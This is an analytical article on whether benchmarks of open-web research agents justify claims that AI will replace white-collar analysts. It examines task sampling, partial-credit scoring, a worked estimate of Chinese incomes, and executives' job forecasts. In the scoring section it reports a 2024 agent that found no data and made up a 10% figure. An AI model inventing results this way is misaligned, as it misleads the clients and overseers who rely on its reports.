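# Can AI agents replace white-collar analysts? Testing research work on the open web and judging the claim of labour substitution

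## The claim that a test score predicts the replacement of analysts

Analysts at banks, investment funds, consultancies and forecasting firms turn scattered information into answers that people can act on. Since 2024, researchers have built tests that give this kind of work to AI systems with access to the public internet, partly in the hope that the scores will help predict the future of such jobs. FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI-assisted research and forecasting to clients in finance and consulting, stated this hope most clearly. In *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, its researchers Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) wrote that they expect good performance on their test to go with the ability to "replace a significant amount of real-world white-collar labor" across several fields.

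### What the test measures

FutureSearch drew its eight tasks from its clients' requests and its own work. A typical task is to estimate how many people pay for a product when the company that sells it has never published the number. An analyst looks for filings, interviews and press reports and decides which of them to trust. She may notice that three articles all copy their figure from a fourth. If she finds revenue but no customer count, she divides the revenue by a plausible average price. Then she writes up the estimate, explaining how she got it and how far off it might be.

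The systems that take the test are agents, which are language models that work in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, until the model gives an answer. FutureSearch's agents could read the first page of Google results, pull excerpts from a web page or PDF, and run Python code, but they could not look at a chart or click a button. Mühlbacher and colleagues treat an agent as a model plus the program around it. The program determines, for example, whether the model keeps an explicit plan or passes subtasks to sub-agents. A score therefore applies to the combination, because the same model can do better or worse in a different program. In the researchers' runs, a simple loop that could delegate subtasks did best on average.

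A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its construct is the ability it is meant to measure, which here is the ability to do messy analytical work on the open web, meaning the public internet as reached through a search engine rather than a supplied folder of files. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score, so a score can be valid for one purpose but not another. For example, a FutureSearch score might be good evidence that one agent finds sources better than a rival, but poor evidence that either could do an analyst's job.

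The paper states its claim in more than one way. It describes the tasks in terms of the *ability* to replace labour, and elsewhere refers to the *potential* for impact. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that good performance corresponds directly to a large economic and societal impact. It is fairer to judge the paper by the milder wording, since the abstract describes a finished suite of tests for which the paper only lays the groundwork. But the difference matters, because an ability to replace people is a fact about agents, whereas impact also depends on what employers, clients and workers do.

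### An early warning

Some people expected language-model agents to change very little, while others expected them to automate white-collar work on a wide scale. Mühlbacher and colleagues started from this disagreement. They thought a well-designed benchmark could give early warning if the second group was right, and they set two requirements for such a benchmark.

One of FutureSearch's aims was for scores to rise in small steps over many model releases. If successive models score 10%, 20% and 30%, an observer can use the trend to estimate when scores will reach 90%. If they score 0%, 0% and then 90%, the observer gets no advance warning. FutureSearch therefore mixed easy tasks with ones on which the best models of 2024 made little progress, and gave credit for partly finished work.

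The other was a clear link to impact, meaning that the tasks should be real versions of work that people widely accept as important. According to the paper, earlier web benchmarks failed on both counts. They asked agents to order a pizza to an address, find a product that matched a description, or list the changes that one programmer had made to a piece of software. Such errands don't make up a meaningful part of any real job. The tasks were also similar in difficulty, and partial credit was either missing or hard to interpret.

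Both demands seem right, but they serve different purposes. A smooth trend in scores supports only a forecast of later scores. A line that reaches 90% in some future year does not predict when a bank will stop recruiting junior analysts. That inference depends entirely on the link between scores and impact, and a smoother trend cannot make up for a weak link. The demands also conflict in practice. Real questions on the live web go stale as their answers and difficulty change, so the plan was to work through real tasks once and then build lasting simulated copies, which would gain continuity but lose some realism.

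A benchmark used as a warning system can also saturate, meaning that the best models reach the top of what it can measure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes Time Horizons, one of the best-known measures of agents' progress, from the evaluation group METR, as already saturated. Early warning is still wanted, however. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) lists the ability to see labour-market disruption as it develops as one of the three foundations of its proposals.

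### Five links from a score to employment

Getting from a benchmark score to fewer employed analysts takes five inferences, and each can fail even if all the earlier ones hold.

1. The score reflects the skill. An agent might instead do well because the answer was in its training data, because the grader was generous, or because it got lucky on a single run. Ruling this out takes fresh tasks, repeated runs and independent graders. Agreement with other benchmarks helps less than one might think: Epoch AI reports that scores correlate highly even across nominally different fields, so a match between two research tests may show only that a model is strong in general.

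2. The skill covers the job's tasks. Analysts also work out with a client what the question is, telephone people who know things that are not online, and defend their numbers in meetings. The evidence needed here is a breakdown of analysts' hours, set against what the test contains. One common starting point is O*NET, the US Labor Department's list of the tasks in each occupation. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation on that list in which the company's model Claude handles every task, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

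3. The agent is cheaper once checking is counted. This takes measured times and prices for people and agents on the same tasks, plus the hours somebody spends reviewing the agent's work and the cost of the errors that slip through.

4. Employers substitute agents for people. The evidence has to come from workplaces: records of use, staffing plans, budgets. A capable and cheap agent may still sit idle because of habit, liability, confidentiality rules or clients who want a person to answer for the result. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports a finding by Anthropic's researchers that actual adoption is a fraction of what the tools could do.

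5. Employment falls. This needs payroll and unemployment data that compare exposed occupations with others over time, and some way of setting aside other causes such as interest rates or a recession. Cheaper analysis may also lead clients to buy more of it.

Read as a claim about ability, FutureSearch's claim extends to the second of these inferences and perhaps the third. If each inference had an 80% chance of holding given those before it, a figure used only for illustration, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In reality each inference holds to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much of the effect remains after all five than whether any of them fails. Job losses can also happen without a high score, because a manager who overrates agents can dismiss analysts whom no agent can replace.

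Economists who model the effects of AI also separate most of these steps. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes AI's role in production with five quantities: the mass of tasks that AI affects, how widely it spreads across them, the gain per task, the share of use that automates rather than assists, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated one. It also includes two frictions in the labour market. A benchmark like FutureSearch's bears mainly on the first quantity. It provides little evidence of how widely AI spreads and none of how many new tasks appear.

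Their model also gives an exact form to the question of cost. Each performance of a task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or capital, and capital includes AI. Capital does the work when

r / α_K < w / (A · α_L)

where r is the rental price of capital, w is the wage, α_K and α_L measure how productive capital and labour are at that task, and A is the stock of ideas, which makes workers more productive at everything. The rule has no separate term for supervision. For an analyst's task one would have to add the reviewer's wages and the expected cost of missed errors to the left-hand side, and on work that is hard to verify those could easily exceed the price of running the agent.

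### Automating, augmenting, not hiring, dismissing

Much confusion about "replacement" comes from using the word for four different changes to a job's tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion to the working paper, treats a job as a bundle of tasks and gives the example of a nurse who keeps her job as those tasks change. AI may automate some of them, such as ordering supplies for the ward, and augment her work on others, such as drafting discharge instructions. She still does some tasks entirely herself, such as bathing a patient, and takes on new ones, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed.

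A firm has automated a task if an agent collects the revenue figures of forty companies and nobody repeats the work. If the agent suggests sources and an analyst reads and weighs them, the firm has augmented a worker. An agent replaces labour, in the sense that matters for employment, only when the employer uses it in place of paid human hours. Epoch AI's polling suggests that this is not yet usual, because people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

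Automation's effect on headcount depends on demand. If agents take over 30% of the hours that a team of ten analysts spends on each project, the firm can do the same work with seven analysts or about 43% more work with all ten. Its choice depends on whether clients want more analysis at the new price.

Korinek and colleagues address a related question with a single number, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set it at 0.5, which makes tasks complements, so when one gets cheaper, spending shifts towards the others. At that value, a task whose cost falls to a quarter of its old level, relative to other prices, takes only half its former share of spending. The human tasks that remain become more valuable. With an elasticity above one, spending would shift towards the cheaper task instead, and they note that published estimates fall on both sides of one. The claim that agents will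 replace analysts therefore depends heavily on this elasticity, which no benchmark of agents measures.

If the firm does decide to keep only seven analysts, it can dismiss three or choose not to replace people who leave. Unlike dismissals, unfilled posts are not announced and do not appear in layoff counts, so a study that looks only for layoffs could miss a good deal of substitution. Unfilled posts mostly affect people who do not yet have a job, which is why forecasts about white-collar work so often concern entry-level positions.

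### What company leaders forecast, and the replies

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Lichtenberg recounts that in May 2025 Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May 2026 he sounded milder, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them far more productive. A month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In the latest report, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, Puri (2026) writes that Amodei warned in November that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers within five years. That moves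 the end of the forecast window from May 2030 to late 2031, and Puri's summary does not mention "half".

Other executives have retreated further. In May 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He no longer foresaw a jobs apocalypse, though he said one might still happen. The same report names HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia among firms that have announced that AI is replacing some of their jobs. In June, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, reversed an earlier forecast. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reports him as saying that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs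 in the next 18 months. In October he cited a much lower forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Sina's *10年内仅5%* (2026) gives as about 5% of human jobs over ten years.

The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, calls the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous". The idea Huang rejects is broader than Amodei's claim, which concerned entry-level white-collar jobs. All four men run businesses that sell AI or the chips behind it, so their forecasts deserve little weight as evidence.

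The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues are more useful because their assumptions are explicit. The figures below are for the United States in 2030. Those for AI use and white-collar employment come from the summary in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Tasks done with AI | GDP, compared with no AI | White-collar employment | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
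| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | little effect | up a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | down about 4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | +32% | down more than 20% | nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the range that Amodei gave in 2025. It would probably require self-improving AI systems and fast adoption. None of the three scenarios comes with a probability. Anthropic reports that some of the outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, and some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet people still do most knowledge-work tasks without it.

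McCrory, one of the paper's authors, gave the most direct answer to his chief executive, Amodei, in July 2026. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far and expected none on unemployment over the following year. Lichtenberg finds this hard to reconcile with Amodei's view, arguing that large-scale substitution should already show up in the data for exposed occupations. McCrory's assessment is evidence against the claim that such substitution is under way, but much weaker evidence against a forecast that runs to 2030. Korinek and colleagues point out that labour-market data showing little change are equally consistent with a future in which the effects stay small and with the early stage of a drastic one. In their model, almost all of the divergence between scenarios comes after 2027. Until then, choosing between the forecasts requires earlier evidence, such as what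 agents can do and what employers use them for.

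## Choosing tasks that stand for analysts' work

An analyst does thousands of pieces of work in a year, from two-minute lookups to valuations that take a week. The benchmarks that imitate this work contain between eight and about a thousand tasks. How much we can learn about the job from a score therefore depends on how the benchmark's designers chose the tasks, and designers have used quite different methods.

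FutureSearch started from the requests that clients pay for. A paid request is good evidence that the answer has value, but weaker evidence of what salaried analysts do, because firms may send out the questions that their own staff lack the time or skill to answer.

Other designers ask practitioners to name the kinds of work they do and write examples of each. This gets closer to what the job involves, but it relies on memory, and people may remember the interesting work better than the work that takes up most of their time.

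Official catalogues such as O*NET offer broader coverage. A designer can start from a list of occupations and look for matching tasks, which leaves less room to favour particular tasks. The drawback is that occupations are coarse categories. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* that general benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval usually tie economic value to broad occupational categories rather than single tasks.

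A designer can also look for tasks with a recorded price or time, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects, and use those hours or dollars to give larger tasks more weight. But only work that is sold separately has a price, and most of an employed analyst's work is never sold that way.

### FutureSearch's eight tasks

FutureSearch's tasks cover five domains: geopolitical, financial and epidemiological forecasting, competitor analysis, and market sizing. Mühlbacher and colleagues print the exact prompts. In short, the agent had to:

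1. list every Chinese AI lab that had trained a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
2. find original sources on how good or bad relations between China and Russia had been since they announced a "friendship without limits";
3. find reliable forecasts bearing on whether bitcoin would trade above $90,000 before 2025;
4. estimate from official figures how many Chinese people have a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year;
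5. work out how long after the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic the first seroprevalence study appeared (a survey that tests blood samples to see how many people have had an infection);
6. estimate how many people were paying for ChatGPT in June 2024;
7. estimate how many research scientists work at OpenAI;
8. trace a blog's figure for paying users of ChatGPT's mobile app to its origin.

The researchers explain why a client might care about every question but the last. Many firms have an interest in how the AI rivalry between the United States and China will play out, and forecasting that requires assessing what Chinese labs can do now. When a new pandemic begins, a forecaster can use the interval from swine flu as a base rate for how soon the first survey of infections will arrive. A company sizing the Chinese market for a product needs to know how many people could afford it.

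These reasons are plausible, but they also show that most of the tasks only have the agent find one input to an analysis. Three of the five domains are kinds of forecasting, yet none of the eight prompts requires a forecast. Somebody else still has to turn the inputs into a probability or a recommendation.

The list is also skewed towards AI companies, which are the subject of half the tasks. Three of those tasks concern OpenAI. This probably reflects who was buying research from a small AI startup in 2024 more than what analysts in general study. Mühlbacher and colleagues call the tasks representative of what investment analysts, consultants and forecasters routinely do, but the tasks were inspired by client requests, which is a looser way of choosing them than sampling those requests at random.

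### What the selection rules leave out

FutureSearch wanted tasks of varying difficulty for its trend, but these took a lot of work to choose, because somebody usually has to more or less solve a task to find out how hard it is. This largely explains why there are only eight tasks. There is also no reason to expect an analyst's week to have the same mix of easy and hard work.

FutureSearch also kept to tasks with only a few plausible solution strategies. Mühlbacher and colleagues list four for the Chinese income question. Each fits a statistical distribution to different official data: the mean and median, the incomes of each fifth of the population, the incomes of each tenth, or the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Because there are so few strategies, a grader can write down in advance what progress looks like on each and award points for it.

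The agents also had text-only tools and could not get past infinite-scroll pages or CAPTCHAs, so a task was fair only if the public text they could reach was enough to answer it.

The ChatGPT task shows how such rules can exclude important work just because it is hard to mark. In June 2024, ChatGPT had three paid tiers: Plus, Team and Enterprise. An analyst could build on public figures for Plus and Enterprise. Team had so little data that its subscribers could be estimated in many different ways, so FutureSearch told agents to leave it out. But the question's stated purpose was to help estimate OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT, and Team subscribers pay too, so the client would still need that number. Estimating it is arguably where an analyst is most valuable, since she has to choose among several poor methods and defend her choice.

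Other designers have filtered tasks in much the same way. *EconWebArena* (Liu and Quan, 2025) excluded candidate tasks that were vague or relied on subjective interpretation. Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements that nobody could evaluate reliably. *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, includes only questions with a single correct answer and "no room for competing interpretations".

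That last rule is hard to keep. One of Vals AI's sample questions is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to its policyholders in 2020 or 2025. A model answered that Centene owed none as a single company-wide plan, but that individual plans had paid rebates in both years, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. The model lost marks because the reference answer was that Centene owed no rebate in either year. A human analyst could have asked which reading the client meant.

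Some filter of this kind is unavoidable, because a task that nobody can grade yields no score. But all these designers' filters tend to exclude work that depends on judgement. If agents are weaker at judgement than at retrieval, all these benchmarks overstate how much of the job agents can do, and averaging several of them would not remove the error.

### How other benchmarks drew their samples

The largest of these samples is in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025), which drew on seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, the consultations suggested that nearly all financial analysts share one core task, researching the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The experts divided this research into nine categories and wrote 537 questions.

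Just over half of the questions (282) fall into three easy categories, which include tasks such as looking up Salesforce's revenue for one quarter. Only 114 are hard, such as working out how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions. OpenAI's o3 came first with 46.8% when each category counted equally, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led by 52.0% to o3's 51.4% when each question counted equally. The gaps are smaller than the margin of error, but the models' order depended on a choice of weights that was not based on evidence about analysts' work.

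By May 2026 the top score on a refreshed version had reached 64.37%. On 12 May Vals AI released a second version with 927 questions and categories closer to the stages of an analyst's work, such as comparing the valuations of similar companies or the prices paid in past takeovers. The best model scored 52% at launch and 57.86% in June. Vals AI has since revised the questions, marking criteria and judges again for version 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that version with 69.47%, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*.

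The scores of 46.8% and 69.47% are not directly comparable, because revising the test can change a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on version 2 and 67.85% on version 2.1, a difference of about nine points. Replacing stale or easy questions is good practice, but it breaks the long, smooth series that FutureSearch wanted for early warning.

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ask agents for complete work products instead of answers to questions. They designed 25 tasks with a former investment banker, five for each of five standard kinds of financial model. In one, a private equity fund is considering buying the games company Electronic Arts largely with borrowed money (a leveraged buyout). The agent must find the company's filings, build a working spreadsheet that projects the fund's returns, and write an investment memo as slides. Of the benchmarks compared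 here, this comes closest to what a junior banker hands to her boss. But the prompt supplies key assumptions about the deal and tells the agent to prefer them where they conflict with the filings, so someone else has already made part of the judgement.

FrontierFinance also gives a reason to distrust task times that people recall or guess. The designers expected a three-statement model, which links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow, to take a person 13 to 16 hours. The experts needed 35 hours for each of the two they built. The designers expected a loan model to take 10 to 12 hours, but the experts built two in 7.5 and 6.5 hours.

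Liu and Quan relied least on practitioners. They had four language models propose 50 tasks each, kept 120 after checking them by hand, and made two variants of each by changing details such as the country or the date. This gave 360 tasks across 82 websites. A typical task is to find the UK inflation rate for March 2025 as published by the Office for National Statistics. The agent has to work through menus, maps and charts, which FutureSearch's agents could not do. But no client asked for any of these numbers, and the tasks reflect what language models in early 2025 produced when prompted for realistic economic research. Liu and Quan also excluded subscription websites, which many professional analysts depend on.

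Zhou and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, recorded the most about each task. Practitioners proposed 1,715 pieces of office work. Experts kept 595 that met a real need and had a clear deliverable, then narrowed these to 282 that were long enough to be challenging, and finally to 100. Each task has a labour time, averaging 2.32 hours, and a price, averaging $6.86. Only about a fifth of the prices come from practitioners' experience of outsourcing similar work, and experts estimated the rest. The averages imply about $3 an hour, so these are junior office jobs at Chinese prices, very different from investment research. The tasks also come with the files needed, so they hardly test work on the open web.

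Even rough weights can change how models rank. GLM-5.2 had the best average score on OmegaUse-OfficeVal, but weighting each task by its hours or price put Qwen3.7-Plus ahead.

| Designers | Benchmark | Tasks | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigeard and colleagues | Finance Agent | 537, later 927 | 46.8% (2025); 69.47% on v2.1 (November 2026) | not scored |
| Liu and Quan | EconWebArena | 360 | 46.9% (May 2025) | 93.3% |
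| Krumdick and colleagues | FrontierFinance | 25 | 70.9%, on ten tasks (April 2026) | 77.2%, on the same ten |
| Zhou and colleagues | OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 100 | 17.91 out of 100 (July 2026) | 27.79 |

The scores can't be compared across rows because each team marks differently. The EconWebArena result is also old. Its project page still listed the original models in March 2026, so the 46-point gap is weak evidence about current agents.

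### From a client's request to a share of the job

Suppose that an agent did all eight of FutureSearch's tasks perfectly. To say how much of an analyst's work it could then take over, one would need to know how her hours divide among kinds of work:

share of hours = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Here sₖ is the share of an analyst's time spent on work of kind k, and pₖ is the share of that work that the agent does well enough to use. Benchmarks provide rough estimates of pₖ, but in place of sₖ they use whatever mix of tasks the designers chose. FutureSearch did not sample how often analysts do each kind of task or how long it takes them, and the practitioners behind the Finance Agent questions gave their judgement of what is common rather than a log of hours.

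The missing numbers matter a great deal. In June 2026 the best scores on Vals AI's second version were above 70% for analysing earnings reports and 23% for financial modelling. If we use these scores as the p's, taking 70% for the first, the formula gives 61% for an analyst who spends 80% of her time on earnings reports and 20% on modelling. With the proportions reversed, it gives 32% for the same agents.

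There is some evidence on how analysts spend their hours. Bigeard and colleagues cite a figure that entry-level finance professionals sometimes spend up to 40% of their week gathering data. At that upper limit, an agent that gathered data flawlessly would cover two-fifths of the week. Vals AI now also publishes a finance index that weights parts of the industry by their share of US GDP. This improves on equal weights, but it doesn't show what analysts in each part do during the week.

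The samples also omit other parts of the job. Agents receive requests that somebody has already clarified. Most of FutureSearch's prompt about China and Russia defines an original source, and expert reviewers resolved ambiguities in the OmegaUse-OfficeVal instructions before any agent received them. The web-based tasks leave out a client's internal accounts and interviews with customers or former employees, and nobody in a benchmark is responsible for a wrong number. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, take a similar view of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test built from long professional tasks. They expect progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

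FutureSearch's designers, Mühlbacher and colleagues, argue that messy research on the open web "underpins a wide range of economically valuable jobs", so a test of it need not reproduce any one job in full. The argument has merit because their claim was about replacing a significant amount of *labour*, which can happen without any single job disappearing. If web research took up 10% of the hours in each of ten equally large occupations, an agent that did all of it would replace as many hours as one whole occupation contains. It is plausible that many jobs involve web research, but the argument also depends on how much of their time it takes up. FutureSearch gathered no data on whether that share is 10% or 2%.

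Krumdick and colleagues use tasks that are much closer to complete pieces of professional work, but their conclusion is more cautious. In their ethics statement, they warn against taking the results as evidence that language models can replace financial professionals.

### A checklist for judging a task sample

- Who wanted the task done before it became a test item? A purchase is the best evidence of demand, and a task that a designer or a language model made up needs some other support.
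- Is the output something a client could use, or an ingredient that a person must still work into a product?
- How many candidate tasks did the designers reject, and on what grounds? Rejecting work because it is hard to mark biases the sample in a way that adding more tasks of the same kind cannot fix.
- Does the mix of tasks match a record of how people in the occupation spend their hours? Without such a record, the average score describes only the designers' mix.
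- Do the overall score and the ranking of agents survive a change of weights, for example from equal weights to hours or prices?
- Which times and prices did somebody record, and which did somebody estimate?
- What did the agent receive at the start? Time that people spent clarifying the question, choosing assumptions or assembling files belongs on the human side of the account.
- Do two scores come from the same version of the test? If not, at least one model should have run on both versions before anyone reads the difference as progress.

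## Scoring partial answers: a market-sizing task worked through

FutureSearch's question about Chinese incomes is worth working through in full because official statistics support several defensible answers and anyone can check the arithmetic. The agent had to estimate from government figures how many people in China have a disposable income (roughly, what they can spend or save) above 100,000 yuan a year. The prompt let it fit a curve to summary figures if it could not find the answer directly.

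### Traps in the sources

A search turns up many figures, but most of them are answers to a different question. According to Mühlbacher and colleagues, China's statistics bureau defines the middle-income group as three-person households that earn between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan a year. The lower limit resembles the threshold in the question, but it is only about 33,000 yuan per person, which is close to the national median. An agent that confuses household with personal income would therefore count around half the country.

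Old data are just as misleading, because Chinese incomes have grown fast. The search results include a McKinsey report that implies a share of about 1%, but it dates from 2006. Even a ten-year-old figure would be far off. In CEIC's *China Income by Income Level*, a commercial copy of the official series, the average income of the richest fifth rises from 47,457 yuan in 2013 to 95,055 in 2023.

Unofficial figures can also clash with the government's. The agents found a claim that the top tenth of earners took 41% of all income in 2015. If that were still true in 2023, the top tenth would average about 161,000 yuan. But the richest fifth averaged 95,055 yuan, so the other half of that fifth would have to average about 29,000. That is impossible, because the fifth below them averaged 50,220. An analyst who did this sum would drop the claim.

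### Four ways to get an answer

In each of the four accepted strategies, an analyst fits a curve to a few official numbers and reads off the share of people with incomes above 100,000 yuan. The usual choice is a log-normal curve, which assumes that the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve. Its two parameters are the centre of that bell curve, μ, and its spread, σ, with a larger σ meaning more inequality.

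**Mean and median.** The National Bureau of Statistics' *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2023* gives a mean of 39,218 yuan per person and a median of 33,036. For a log-normal curve the median equals e^μ and the mean equals e^(μ + σ²/2), so the gap between them determines the spread:

σ² = 2 ln(39,218 / 33,036) ≈ 0.343, so σ ≈ 0.586

z = (ln 100,000 − ln 33,036) / 0.586 ≈ 1.89

The threshold is 1.89 standard deviations above the centre, which leaves 2.9% of people above it. In a population of about 1.41 billion, that is 41 million.

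The National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for 2023 gives the average income of each fifth as 9,215, 20,442, 32,195, 50,220 and 95,055 yuan. The first curve is too equal by comparison, because it implies an average of about 15,000 yuan for the poorest fifth and 78,000 for the richest.

One can instead choose σ so that the richest fifth gets the right share of all income, which is 95,055 out of 207,127, or 45.9%. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below x, the condition is

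Φ(σ − 0.842) = 0.459, so σ ≈ 0.738

With the five-group average of 41,425 yuan as the mean, this puts 5.9% of people above 100,000 yuan. The official mean is somewhat lower, probably because the groups are fifths of households and poorer households tend to be larger. Using the official mean lowers the answer to 5.1%.

Mühlbacher and colleagues mention a World Bank series on the share of income that goes to the top tenth, and use 29.4% as an example. Applying the same method to that share and the official mean gives 5.1%. At the time, the series ended in 2020, so this estimate combines data from different years.

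One strategy combines the Gini coefficient with either the mean or the median. For a log-normal curve, the Gini coefficient is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1. Li, Li and Wan (2018), in *Top incomes in China*, report a coefficient of 0.464 for 2016 from an academic household survey. Combining it with the official mean for 2023 gives 6.6%, while using the official median gives 10%.

| Figures used for the fit | Share above 100,000 yuan | People |
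|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 2.9% | 41 million |
| Mean and top tenth's share | 5.1% | 72 million |
| Averages by fifths | 5.9% | 83 million |
| Mean and Gini coefficient | 6.6% | 93 million |
| Median and Gini coefficient | 10% | 145 million |

Small choices within a strategy also affect the estimate. The paper's outline of an ideal solution suggests placing the 80th percentile roughly midway between the averages of the top two fifths, and treating the other boundaries the same way. With exact midpoints, the fitted curve puts 12% of people above the threshold. A careful analyst would reject this curve because it also implies a national mean of about 51,000 yuan, 30% above the official one.

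A study by Li and colleagues provides an outside check. Mühlbacher and colleagues infer a share of about 7% from a later version of it, though they would not accept that as an answer because the prompt asked for official figures. In the 2018 version, an income of 101,300 yuan was enough to enter the top 2% in 2016, so an agent that copied the table would answer "about 2%". Raising the thresholds in line with the growth in average incomes since then brings the share to roughly 6% or 7%.

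Household surveys also miss many of the rich. *Correction of China's income inequality for missing top incomes* (Wan and Yu, 2023) found that the main academic survey missed 0.68% of the population and 6.19% of total income in 2018. If the official survey has a similar gap, the true share is up to 0.7 percentage points higher than the fitted estimates.

### Why the method needs marks of its own

A fair reference answer is therefore a range, perhaps 3% to 7%, with the upper half better supported. The range also changes with new data. Official figures for 2025, in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Households’ Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*, raise the mean-and-median fit's result from 2.9% to 4.5%.

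With a range this wide, the final number is weak evidence of how well the agent worked. One of the 2024 agents, running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, kept repeating nearly the same search, found no usable data and then made up a figure of 10%. If the true figure is 6.5%, the made-up one is as close as a sound fit that gives 3%, and a grader who looked only at the answer could not tell the two apart. The difference matters to a client because an agent that invents a number this time may be off by a factor of ten next time.

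Grading the method is also difficult, because the grader has to be right about it. For the mean-and-median strategy, the rubric (the list of marking criteria) includes a criterion for noticing that children and some others have no income. An agent was supposed to exclude these people and fit the curve to everyone else. If a fifth of the population had no income, this step would roughly double the estimate, from 2.9% to 5.9%. Mühlbacher and colleagues faulted all four agents running on OpenAI's o1-preview for leaving it out.

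However, the official figures do not need that correction. The National Bureau of Statistics finds the median by ranking households by income per head, so a child in a family of three counts as having a third of the family's income. The bureau's mean and median do not measure each person's own earnings, which would include many zeros, though the question could be read as asking about them. The paper's formula for the correction also contains an error, since it gives a negative percentile whenever more than half the population has an income. On this criterion, the agents that skipped the step arguably handled the official data better than the rubric did.

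Grading by strategy also penalises an agent that finds a good route nobody foresaw. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for grading the whole course of an agent's research, partly addresses this by constructing 650 tasks with planted traps and known ideal paths, so the grader knows in advance where an agent could go wrong. This makes the tasks less realistic, because an analyst working with Chinese income data has to find out for herself where the contradictions are.

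### The scoring rule

FutureSearch's graders marked each criterion as a success, a partial success, a failure, or not applicable if the agent never got far enough to attempt it. For a strategy with n criteria,

strategy score = (successes + ⅓ × partial successes) / n

The end-to-end score is 1 for a good final answer, ⅓ for a partly good one and 0 otherwise. The final score combines the two, using whichever strategy the agent did best on:

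final score = ½ × best strategy score + ½ × end-to-end score

Suppose an agent meets three of five criteria, partly meets a fourth, and gives a partly right answer. Its strategy score is (3 + ⅓)/5 = 0.667 and its end-to-end score is 0.333, so its final score is 0.5.

An agent that completes every step and then fails to produce an answer also scores 0.5. This makes the score useful for early warning, because it can start to rise before any agent finishes the task. It is less useful for judging whether agents can replace analysts, because a supervisor could complete the second agent's work in minutes, while the first agent's half-right answer might take her an hour to correct. The criteria also count equally however long they take, so the score does not measure what share of an analyst's time the agent would save.

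The weight of one third is a convention as well. If a partial success counted for half, the agent in the example would score 0.6 for the same work.

Partial scores can make agents look much closer to finishing than they are. On *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, OpenAI's Deep Research had a partial completion score of 0.54 but fully succeeded on only 28% of tasks.

FutureSearch's rule also gives a false answer the same end-to-end score, 0, as an admission that the agent could not find an answer. A client would much prefer the admission. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a newer agent system, uses an in-house test of 41 search tasks that deducts points for wrong assertions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Deducting points seems the better rule for work that somebody will act on.

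### What the 2024 agents scored

FutureSearch tested five models: o1-preview, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 from Meta. It ran them in four designs: a simple loop called ReAct, and three others that add an explicit plan, sub-agents, or both. GPT-4o mini could not handle sub-agents, which left 18 combinations, and each ran once on each task.

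These models are now far behind the best, so their scores are of historical interest. But it is still useful to know that their ranking depended on the averaging method.

| How the four designs count | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0.226 | 0.259 |
| Best single design | 0.290 | 0.358 |
| Best design for each task | 0.406 | 0.385 |

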